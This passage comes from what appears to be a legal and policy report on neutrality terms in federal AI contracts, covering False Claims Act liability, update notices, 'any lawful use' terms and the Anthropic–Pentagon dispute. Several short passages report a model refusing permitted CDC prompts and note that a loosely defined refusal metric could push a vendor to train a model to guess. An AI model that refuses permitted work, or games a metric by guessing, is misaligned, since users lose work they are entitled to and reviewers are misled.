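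| Decommissioning costs on a $4 million order | Vendor pays with GSA's cap | Government pays with GSA's cap | Vendor pays without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800,000 | $800,000 | $0 | $800,000 |
| $1.4 million | $1 million | $400,000 | $1.4 million |
| $3 million | $1 million | $2 million | $3 million |

The vendor would probably challenge some of the costs in the last column as unreasonable. GSA's June draft covered only "reasonable" decommissioning costs, as Pullin and colleagues noted, and left the contracting officer to set the cap as a percentage of the contract's value. A fixed 25% avoids that negotiation, but it ties the cap to the price of the order, which may have little to do with removal costs. At 25%, GSA's cap on a one-dollar chatbot license would be 25 cents, even if removing the chatbot cost $200,000.

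The value of an order can also be ambiguous. If the $4 million covered a first year and three optional years at $1 million each, a vendor terminated in the first year could argue that the cap was $250,000. An office should state the dollar amount.

The Energy Department's clause doesn't mention decommissioning costs or a cap on them. The executive order requires a term charging those costs to the vendor, so a contracting officer who uses the clause has to add one. A military office that writes its own contract must also include that term, and it can decide whether to negotiate a cap. The order doesn't mention a cap, and someone could argue that adding one departs from the instruction to charge the vendor.

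Still, a cap seems reasonable for most purchases. A reseller that earns 3% on a $4 million order makes $120,000, so even GSA's limit is more than eight times its profit. Vendors will also charge for the risk. A vendor that estimates a 2% chance of a $3 million bill would need to add $60,000 to its price to cover the expected loss, compared with $20,000 under a $1 million cap. A cautious company would add more or decline to bid, because a single $3 million bill could ruin it.

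GSA's cap covers only decommissioning costs. It doesn't limit what a vendor might owe for a replacement product or for fraud.

### The False Claims Act

McCarter & English's *Flag On The Field* warns that noncompliance could breach the contract and violate the False Claims Act, particularly if federal users report it. The Act lets the government recover money from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal payment, or causes someone else to make one. Private people can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the recovery, usually 15% to 30%. A developer's own employee could therefore bring a case over internal test results the government has never seen.

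A vendor that breaches its contract is liable under the False Claims Act only if it claimed payment and the claim, or a statement supporting it, was false or misleading. The falsehood must also have been material to the government's decision to pay, and the vendor must have known about it, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth. The Act doesn't require proof that the vendor specifically intended to defraud the government.

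Writing "material" into the contract helps prove materiality, one of these elements, but doesn't settle it. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the government's decision to label a term a condition of payment is relevant but not automatically decisive. If the government pays a claim in full despite actually knowing about a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation wasn't material.

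User reports can therefore help either side. If the Army command forwards 50 complaints and the vendor keeps certifying that its chatbot complies, the complaints are evidence that the vendor knew of a problem. But if the command keeps paying every invoice without objection, the vendor can argue that the government didn't care much about neutrality. A contracting officer who needs to keep the chatbot running should at least state in writing that payment doesn't waive the government's rights.

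#### What would prove a knowing false claim

The biased answer about veterans' health care is weak evidence. The same model might answer the question fairly an hour later, and the vendor had probably never seen the answer before the complaint. If the vendor promised only to make reasonable efforts, or only that the model wouldn't systematically favor a party, one slanted answer doesn't show that the promise was false.

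An internal email about the vendor's own tests would be much stronger evidence. It might show, for example, that the vendor's staff found the chatbot favored one party in 20% of pairs before the vendor reported a figure of 3% to the government. Other strong evidence would be a hidden prompt to favor a party when the vendor had denied having one, or a certificate for a yearly re-verification that never took place. In each case, someone can compare a specific statement with a fact the vendor knew. The Act is therefore likely to matter more for the documents vendors submit than for the answers their models give.

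The vagueness of "neutral" gives vendors only partial protection. The Supreme Court held in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023) that knowledge under the Act depends on what the defendant actually believed, even when the rule is ambiguous. A vendor that honestly thought its model was neutral therefore has a good defense, but one whose managers wrote that the model plainly broke the rule can't defend itself with a more generous definition that its lawyers found later.

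A reseller that innocently passes on a developer's false model card may also lack the knowledge required for liability. The developer could still be liable for causing the false claim, even though it never invoiced the government.

#### The possible damages

Under the Act, the government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each false claim, set in 2025 at $14,308 to $28,619. Suppose the Army's vendor submitted six monthly invoices totaling $2 million while concealing a partisan system prompt. If a court found the chatbot worthless to the government, the loss would be $2 million and the vendor could owe $6 million plus up to about $172,000 in penalties. If the court found that the command still received 90% of the value it paid for, the loss would be $200,000 and the vendor could owe between about $690,000 and $770,000, including penalties.

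The second calculation seems more realistic for a chatbot that people used mostly for memos and travel questions, and a vendor would argue for it in any case.

A vendor can reduce the multiple from three to two by reporting its own violation to the officials who investigate false claims. It must do so within 30 days of learning of the violation, cooperate fully, and report before any case has begun and before it knows of an investigation. GSA's clause also requires contractors to notify the contracting officer of a material violation within 72 hours, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. That notice may not earn the reduction, because the contracting officer may not count as one of the officials specified in the Act.

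### When an update changes the model's behavior

A chatbot that passes a test in January can fail it in March because the developer has changed the model, its prompts or its filters. Users may notice only a different style of answer. An update can also undo an earlier correction, so the vendor should rerun previously failed pairs before each release.

Energy's notice rule sets no period. According to the law firm Venable (2026), GSA's June draft required notice at least 30 days before a planned material change. GSA's final clause instead gives contractors seven calendar days to report a material change that significantly increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful. Zava points out that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the clause doesn't require advance notice. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated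 it and any negative effects the contractor found.

Suppose the Army's vendor installs an update on March 2, discovers on March 16 that the update made political answers more slanted, and notifies the command on March 23. The vendor has met the seven-day deadline, but staff have used the slanted version for three weeks. A vendor that never tests for bias might not notice the change. The seven-day rule therefore needs to be paired with a requirement to test each update before release or soon afterward.

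GSA's clause gives the buyer more time when a contractor discontinues or replaces a whole model. As Zava describes it, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to provide access to the successor alongside the old model for at least 30 days if the new version is major and 15 if it is minor. The command could run its question pairs on both models during that time and raise any problem before it loses the old one. The buyer wouldn't get this overlap if the contractor only changed the system prompt on the same model.

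The right is also weaker when another company controls the model. The contractor then has to pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. Developers sometimes give reasonable notice anyway. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic told customers that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 61 days later.

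GSA's clause lets the government run automated tests on the system as its users receive it, so the command doesn't have to rely on notices. The contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools. The command could run the same 50 question pairs every week and carry out a full test if the results shifted. This would catch some unannounced changes within days. The command would also have dated results from before and after an update, which are much better evidence than an employee's memory that the chatbot used to be fairer.

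If the vendor replaces the model while a complaint is open, the command should test the new version before pursuing the complaint further, because the update may have removed the bias unintentionally. The old results would still matter for any payment dispute or fraud case about the earlier period.

### The record of enforcement

It is unclear whether any agency has yet suspended, terminated or forced changes to a contract because a model violated the two principles. Harper's report on the Pentagon memo, Will's report on GSA's clause and Wiley's alert mention no such case, but all three cover the rules rather than their enforcement. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is about usage limits, not the two principles.

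The Pentagon's templates and GSA's final clause both date from the fall of 2026, so there has been little time for a case under either. But OMB's requirement for contract terms is a year old, so an agency could have enforced an earlier contract.

Most enforcement would also be hard to see from outside. The government normally records default terminations in a public database on contractors, but it doesn't publish past-performance evaluations, and it rarely announces cure notices or withheld payments. A vendor that changed a system prompt after a complaint would have little reason to publicize it, and a command that let a one-year chatbot order expire wouldn't have to explain why.

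## Disputes over usage limits and legal challenges to the terms

The Pentagon's templates implement the OMB memo, which requires each vendor to submit its acceptable use policy. However, the January 2026 Department of War strategy requires the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials could therefore reject a model because of the policy its vendor submitted, even if the vendor provided every document the templates request.

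The two rules don't strictly contradict each other. OMB doesn't prescribe what a policy must contain, so a vendor could submit one with no military limits. A dispute is more likely when a developer has one policy for the public and another for the military. If a vendor submits the public version, which bans weapons work, and the contracting officer incorporates the whole proposal into the contract, the vendor could later argue that the Army accepted the ban. The vendor should submit the policy that will govern the sale, and the contract should state which document prevails in a conflict.

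### The order for "any lawful use" language

Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. Under such a term, a vendor's policy can't forbid something the law allows. The term doesn't make any new use legal. But the parties may disagree about what the law allows, and in practice the military will usually decide first. *Governance as a "Blocker"* argues that the language shifts responsibility for managing risk from the vendor to the government.

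The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a standard clause. An undated law-firm post on LexBlog said the language was not yet public, and Harper mentions no such clause among the October templates. The clause may already be in contracts that outsiders can't read. Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the department's recent deals with AI companies appear to give it more control over how it uses their models.

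GSA tried similar wording and then withdrew it. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that under the March draft, content moderation and model guardrails could not block lawful government tasks, though vendors didn't have to retrain a model or alter its weights to comply. A vendor would have had to switch off a filter that blocked a lawful request, but not remove a refusal the model had learned in training. The June revision removed the requirement to produce outputs for "all lawful purposes", a change EPIC welcomed. It also pulled back from a license for "any lawful Government purpose", according to Crowell & Moring. A military office that orders through GSA and wants such a term will probably have to add it to the order.

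The Department of War strategy also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. A program office might ask the board to waive the paperwork for the two principles because they rest on an executive order rather than a statute, but a department can't cancel the president's instructions to it.

### Whether a safety refusal counts as ideological

A usage limit is a promise the customer makes, and the vendor may have no technical means of enforcing it. Refusals come from the model or its filters, so a model could decline some lawful uses even if the contract allows all of them.

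Hegseth dealt with ideology and usage limits in a single paragraph, under a heading that rejects "Utopian Idealism". His ban on ideological "tuning" covers only tuning that interferes with objectively truthful responses, so it is narrower than the heading suggests. A model that declines to plan a cyberattack has not given an untrue response, and a general refusal to help make nerve agents does not favor a party or, on any ordinary reading, an ideology.

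The opposite view has some merit. The OMB memo lists safety filters among the matters "directly relevant" to the two principles. The belief that a machine shouldn't choose whom to kill is also a moral judgment, and a developer that trains a model to act on it has intentionally built that judgment into the model. Whether the judgment is "ideological" is unclear because the term is undefined.

Testing a chatbot with the same request about opposing political groups can settle many of these cases. If it helps monitor conservative protesters but not progressive ones, the refusal is partisan and would violate the neutrality principle even if the developer called it a safety measure. Refusing to help monitor any protesters, whatever their politics, is even-handed but could still breach an "any lawful use" term, depending on whether the monitoring is legal and whether the term covers what the model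 does as well as what the customer may do. An office that wants to prevent both partisan refusals and refusals of lawful requests should write a separate term for each.

#### The "minimal refusal rates" document

In September, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the department had sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". The phrase appears in a heavily redacted document that The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The document expands a two-year prototype deal worth up to $200 million.

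It is disputed whether OpenAI ever agreed to the phrase. Another document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version with the same number. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and a government lawyer confirmed that this was the executed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI says that it rejected the wording in a draft and that the department agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase isn't in any current contract with OpenAI, according to *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026), a summary of the story by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Unlike OpenAI's account, the spokesman's statement doesn't rule out that an earlier contract contained the phrase.

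The document is good evidence that someone at the department wanted fewer refusals, but not that anyone there considered refusals ideological. A military buyer has a practical reason to want few refusals, since a model that won't discuss explosives is of little use to a bomb disposal unit.

The phrase could conflict with truth-seeking if a contract didn't define it, because a careless grader might count an admission of uncertainty as a refusal. Suppose an office gives a chatbot 1,000 lawful tasks and gets no direct answer to 40. If 25 of those responses explain that the evidence is insufficient, the refusal rate is 1.5%, not 4%. A vendor judged on the higher figure could improve its score by training the model to guess.

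### The Anthropic dispute

The best-known dispute over usage limits involved Anthropic, whose Claude models the military had used since 2024. In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic said Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated the mass surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that no vendor should be able to veto lawful military decisions.

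On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. It refused. On February 27, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) describes that label as more typical for companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments. Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had relied on two statutes with different routes to judicial review.

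On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, denied it due process and violated the statute behind one designation. But on September 25, a panel of the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation 2 to 1. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). The majority also rejected the constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

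On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials filed a brief supporting the request, arguing that the panel's decision threatens all defense contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

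Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). Thayer accepted that national security doesn't end judicial review, but argued that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful uses. By contrast, Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the D.C. Circuit for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

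#### What the dispute implies for neutrality terms

Both courts considered whether the government could exclude a company after a disagreement over military uses. They did not consider whether the government may require balanced answers about taxes or immigration, and their rulings don't settle whether the 2025 executive order is lawful.

The dispute shows how officials can conflate usage limits with ideology. The disagreement was about weapons and surveillance, but Trump called Anthropic a "woke" company and Hegseth attributed its position to "Silicon Valley ideology". These remarks give a vendor with strict safety limits a reason to ask for a definition of neutrality before it signs, although they don't establish how a contracting officer would apply the principle.

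In the case, the government also repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model instead of one made for government, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record suggesting that the agency considered the limits malicious or even negligent. Office buyers will probably encounter this kind of refusal more often than one based on principle.

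If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, an official could try to treat a concealed political instruction in a model as a supply-chain risk. The vendor would then face removal from the department's systems instead of a notice to correct the fault. The government had told the California court that Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" to reflect its own moral and policy judgments, a fear similar to the executive order's concern about developers who encode their views. Such a designation seems far-fetched for a chatbot that drafts memos, since the statute concerns national security. But the industry association CCIA warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a risk and leaves contractors less certain.

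Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the ruling may make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the department. Most remedies open to a vendor that objects to a neutrality term don't require publicity, at least at first.

### What a vendor can do

Suppose an Army command issues a solicitation for a staff chatbot, with proposals due on March 1, 2027. The solicitation requires a model that is "ideologically neutral" and available for "any lawful use" but defines neither phrase. A developer wants the contract but thinks the terms are too vague to price.

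#### Ask questions during the solicitation

The developer should first send written questions before the command's deadline for them. It could ask whether a correct statement of fact can count as bias, who will write the test, whether an even-handed safety refusal breaches either term, and which version of its usage policy will apply. Asking takes little effort, and the command may have copied the wording without thinking about it.

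Agencies usually send the answers to every competitor, so the developer shouldn't reveal confidential details of its training. It should also ask the command to put any important answer into a formal amendment, because an email from a program official may not bind the contracting officer.

Asking about an unclear term also protects the developer in a later dispute. Courts often read an unclear contract term against the government if the government wrote it. But a vendor generally loses that advantage if it didn't ask about an obvious ambiguity that it noticed or should have noticed. The ambiguity in "ideologically neutral" is very obvious, so a developer that doesn't ask what it means could lose the advantage.

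#### Protest before the award

If the answers don't help, the developer can protest the terms of the solicitation to the Army, GAO or the US Court of Federal Claims. A protest to GAO about a visible defect in the solicitation must be filed before proposals are due. A vendor that objects to the word "neutral" only after losing the competition is almost certainly too late, and the Court of Federal Claims applies a similar rule.

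GAO has 100 days to decide a protest, so it would have to rule by June 6 on one filed on February 26. In the meantime, the Army generally couldn't award the contract unless a senior official found that urgent and compelling circumstances required it. Filing at the Court of Federal Claims wouldn't automatically pause the award, so the developer would have to ask a judge to pause it.

The developer is unlikely to win by arguing that the Army has no legitimate need for a nonpartisan chatbot, because GAO gives agencies wide discretion to decide what they need. GAO also isn't the place to argue that an executive order is unconstitutional. The developer has a better chance if it argues that the solicitation gives vendors too little information to compete intelligently and on equal terms. That argument is strongest if the command plans to score neutrality but doesn't explain how. If officials later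 use a test that wasn't in the solicitation, a losing vendor can protest the award on that ground, usually within ten days of learning that the test was used.

Some purchases are harder to protest. GAO can hear most protests against a military order under an existing multiple-vendor contract only if the order exceeds a threshold, which Congress raised to $35 million in the fiscal 2025 defense act. Orders under GSA's Schedule have been an exception. For prototype agreements, which fall outside the ordinary procurement rules, GAO can review little beyond whether the agency was entitled to use one. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that the 2025 deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were for prototypes, so the largest developers may have the least use for GAO protests.

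#### File a claim under the contract

Suppose the developer wins a contract that doesn't clearly define neutrality. Six months later, the command decides the chatbot is biased, withholds $150,000 and tells the developer to retrain it. The developer thinks the chatbot complies and the command is asking for something new.

Under the Contract Disputes Act, the developer can send the contracting officer a written claim stating the amount and the reasons. Because the amount exceeds $100,000, the developer must certify that the claim is made in good faith and that its supporting data are accurate. The contracting officer then has 60 days to decide or to name a date for a decision. If the decision is unfavorable or doesn't come, the developer can take the case to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. It has 90 days from receiving a decision to go to the board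 and 12 months to go to the court.

The developer could ask for the $150,000, and for the cost of the retraining if it did it, by arguing that the command had changed the contract. In most cases it would have to keep working while the dispute continued. A vendor that the government terminates for default can appeal that decision directly.

A contract claim suits a dispute about what "neutral" means, since boards and courts routinely interpret unclear terms. It is less useful for arguing that the government had no right to ask for neutrality, because the vendor agreed to the term. Normally only the company that signed the contract can bring the claim, so a developer that sells through a reseller has to persuade the reseller to do it.

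#### Bring a constitutional suit

A vendor that thinks the requirement itself violates the First Amendment can sue in federal district court to block it. The vendor must show a concrete injury, such as a lost contract or an imminent demand to change its model; a general objection to the executive order is not enough. The government will probably reply that the case is a contract dispute and belongs in the Court of Federal Claims. That argument has been stronger since the Supreme Court's order in *Department of Education v. California* (2025), which let the government stop paying grants because the challengers seemed to be enforcing a contractual right to money. A vendor can rebut the argument more easily if it seeks to block a rule without asking for payment.

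Such suits also take time. Anthropic waited 171 days for the California ruling and 200 for the one in Washington, on a schedule the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse describes as expedited. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in the meantime, contrasting the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judicial management of military technology during a conflict. Courts would defer much less to the military in a dispute over an office chatbot, but a one-year order could still be half over before a court ruled.

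### The First Amendment argument

The First Amendment restricts what the government may do to private speech. A company that challenges the two principles must identify the speech at stake, and legal scholars disagree about whether a chatbot's answers count as speech.

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment often protects what AI models produce. They reason that a model has no rights of its own, but the company that shapes its answers and the people who read them do. Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), arguing that a developer doesn't choose or even know what its model will output in a given conversation, so the answer doesn't communicate the developer's message. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to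 show as expression, but it didn't decide how far that reasoning extends to automated systems.

A system prompt is easier to classify than an answer, because a developer that writes "present the case for and against each policy" has expressed a view about how to discuss politics. Salib's argument is therefore strongest against a claim about a single unplanned answer and weaker against a claim about deliberate instructions, which are the subject of the executive order's sentence on developers.

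#### The government as a buyer

Even if the answers are speech, the government has much more freedom when it spends money than when it regulates. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let it fund family planning clinics on the condition that staff not counsel patients about abortion within the funded project, though the clinics could still do so outside the project with other money. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Court upheld a law requiring officials to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding arts grants. It explained that vague criteria matter less when the government acts as a patron than when it punishes people.

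*Finley* makes it hard for vendors to argue that "neutral" is too vague. But the Court also said the case would be different if officials used subjective criteria to penalize disfavored viewpoints. A vendor could point out that the executive order calls DEI a dogma but names no conservative idea as one.

These cases concerned grants, whose recipients mostly speak for themselves. The government probably has a stronger argument for control when it is buying a product. A recruiting chatbot on an Army website speaks for the Army, which has no duty to give its critics equal time there. Even Judge Lin, who ruled against the Pentagon on nearly everything else, wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

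#### Limits on conditions outside the contract

The leading case for vendors is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had offered money to groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad on the condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the condition as applied to American groups, holding that the government may define the program it pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside it.

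Scholars have long disagreed about how courts should enforce that line. Kathleen Sullivan argued in *Unconstitutional Conditions* (1989) that courts should closely examine any benefit that pressures people to give up a basic liberty, because the government could otherwise obtain by bargaining what it can't command. Cass Sunstein replied in *Why the Unconstitutional Conditions Doctrine Is an Anachronism* (1990) that no single doctrine can separate good conditions from bad ones, and that courts should examine the government's reasons in each setting. Under Sunstein's approach, the Army has a good reason to want a balanced chatbot for its staff, but it would be much harder to find a reason for it to care what the same company tells private customers.

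A separate line of cases forbids retaliation. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a trash hauler said a county had ended his contract because he criticized its officials. The Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation, but judges must weigh the contractor's speech against the government's interests as a manager. It left open whether companies bidding for new work get the same protection. However, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites an appeals court case that applied the balancing test to a refusal to award contracts.

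Judge Lin declined to use that test for Anthropic because the government had gone far beyond ending a contract. It had barred the company from every agency and told defense contractors not to do business with it. She added that Anthropic would have won under the test anyway. A vendor that lost only one chatbot order after criticizing an official would probably have to satisfy that test, which is more forgiving to the government. The vendor's claim wouldn't depend on whether an LLM's answers are speech, since an essay or interview by its chief executive is plainly speech.

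#### A model altered only for the government

Suppose a developer sells one version of its chatbot to the public and another to the Army. The Army's contract requires a system prompt that tells the model to present both parties' positions fairly, and the public version does not change.

A First Amendment challenge to this term would probably fail. The term defines the product the Army is paying for, much as the abortion rule in *Rust* defined the funded project, and the developer can still give everyone else whatever answers it likes. Developers already make separate government versions of their models, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov.

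The developer would have a somewhat better case if the Army required the model to give false answers or avoid a subject needed for an accurate answer. In *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001), the Court struck down a rule that stopped government-funded lawyers from challenging welfare laws, partly because it distorted their work as lawyers. A developer could argue that a ban on discussing unconscious bias similarly distorts a research tool. But the comparison is not very close, because those lawyers represented clients against the government, while a staff chatbot serves the government's own employees. The developer could more simply object that the requirement conflicts with the truth-seeking principle.

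#### A model altered for everyone

The developer's case is much stronger if the Army refuses to buy unless the company also changes its public chatbot. The Army doesn't need that change to get balanced answers for its own staff. The condition would apply to speech outside the contract, as in the HIV/AIDS case, and would let officials influence what millions of private users read. In *Moody*, the Court said that a government can't override private companies' editorial choices to achieve what it considers a better ideological balance. An official who informally made the same demand and threatened to cancel other work might also violate *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), which forbids officials to coerce private parties in order to suppress speech.

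The case is harder when the contract covers only the Army's version, but the developer also changes its public model because it can't afford to maintain two. Suppose the second version would cost $2 million a year and the contract pays $500,000. The government would say that the company made a business decision and could have declined the work. That is probably right for a single contract. But the company could reply that a condition that doesn't mention the public model can have the same effect as one that does, especially if every federal agency imposes it at once. The small developers with the best evidence of this pressure would also be the least able to afford a lawsuit.

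The executive order makes this problem worse because it covers how companies develop their models. A system prompt can differ between customers, but a developer normally pre-trains a model once and builds all its versions on the result. If an official required the pre-training itself to comply, the developer could hardly do so without changing what it sells to everyone. The order also states a reluctance to regulate the private marketplace, which supports a narrower reading. A military office can write that reading into its contract by applying the neutrality term only to the version it receives and its prompts and filters.
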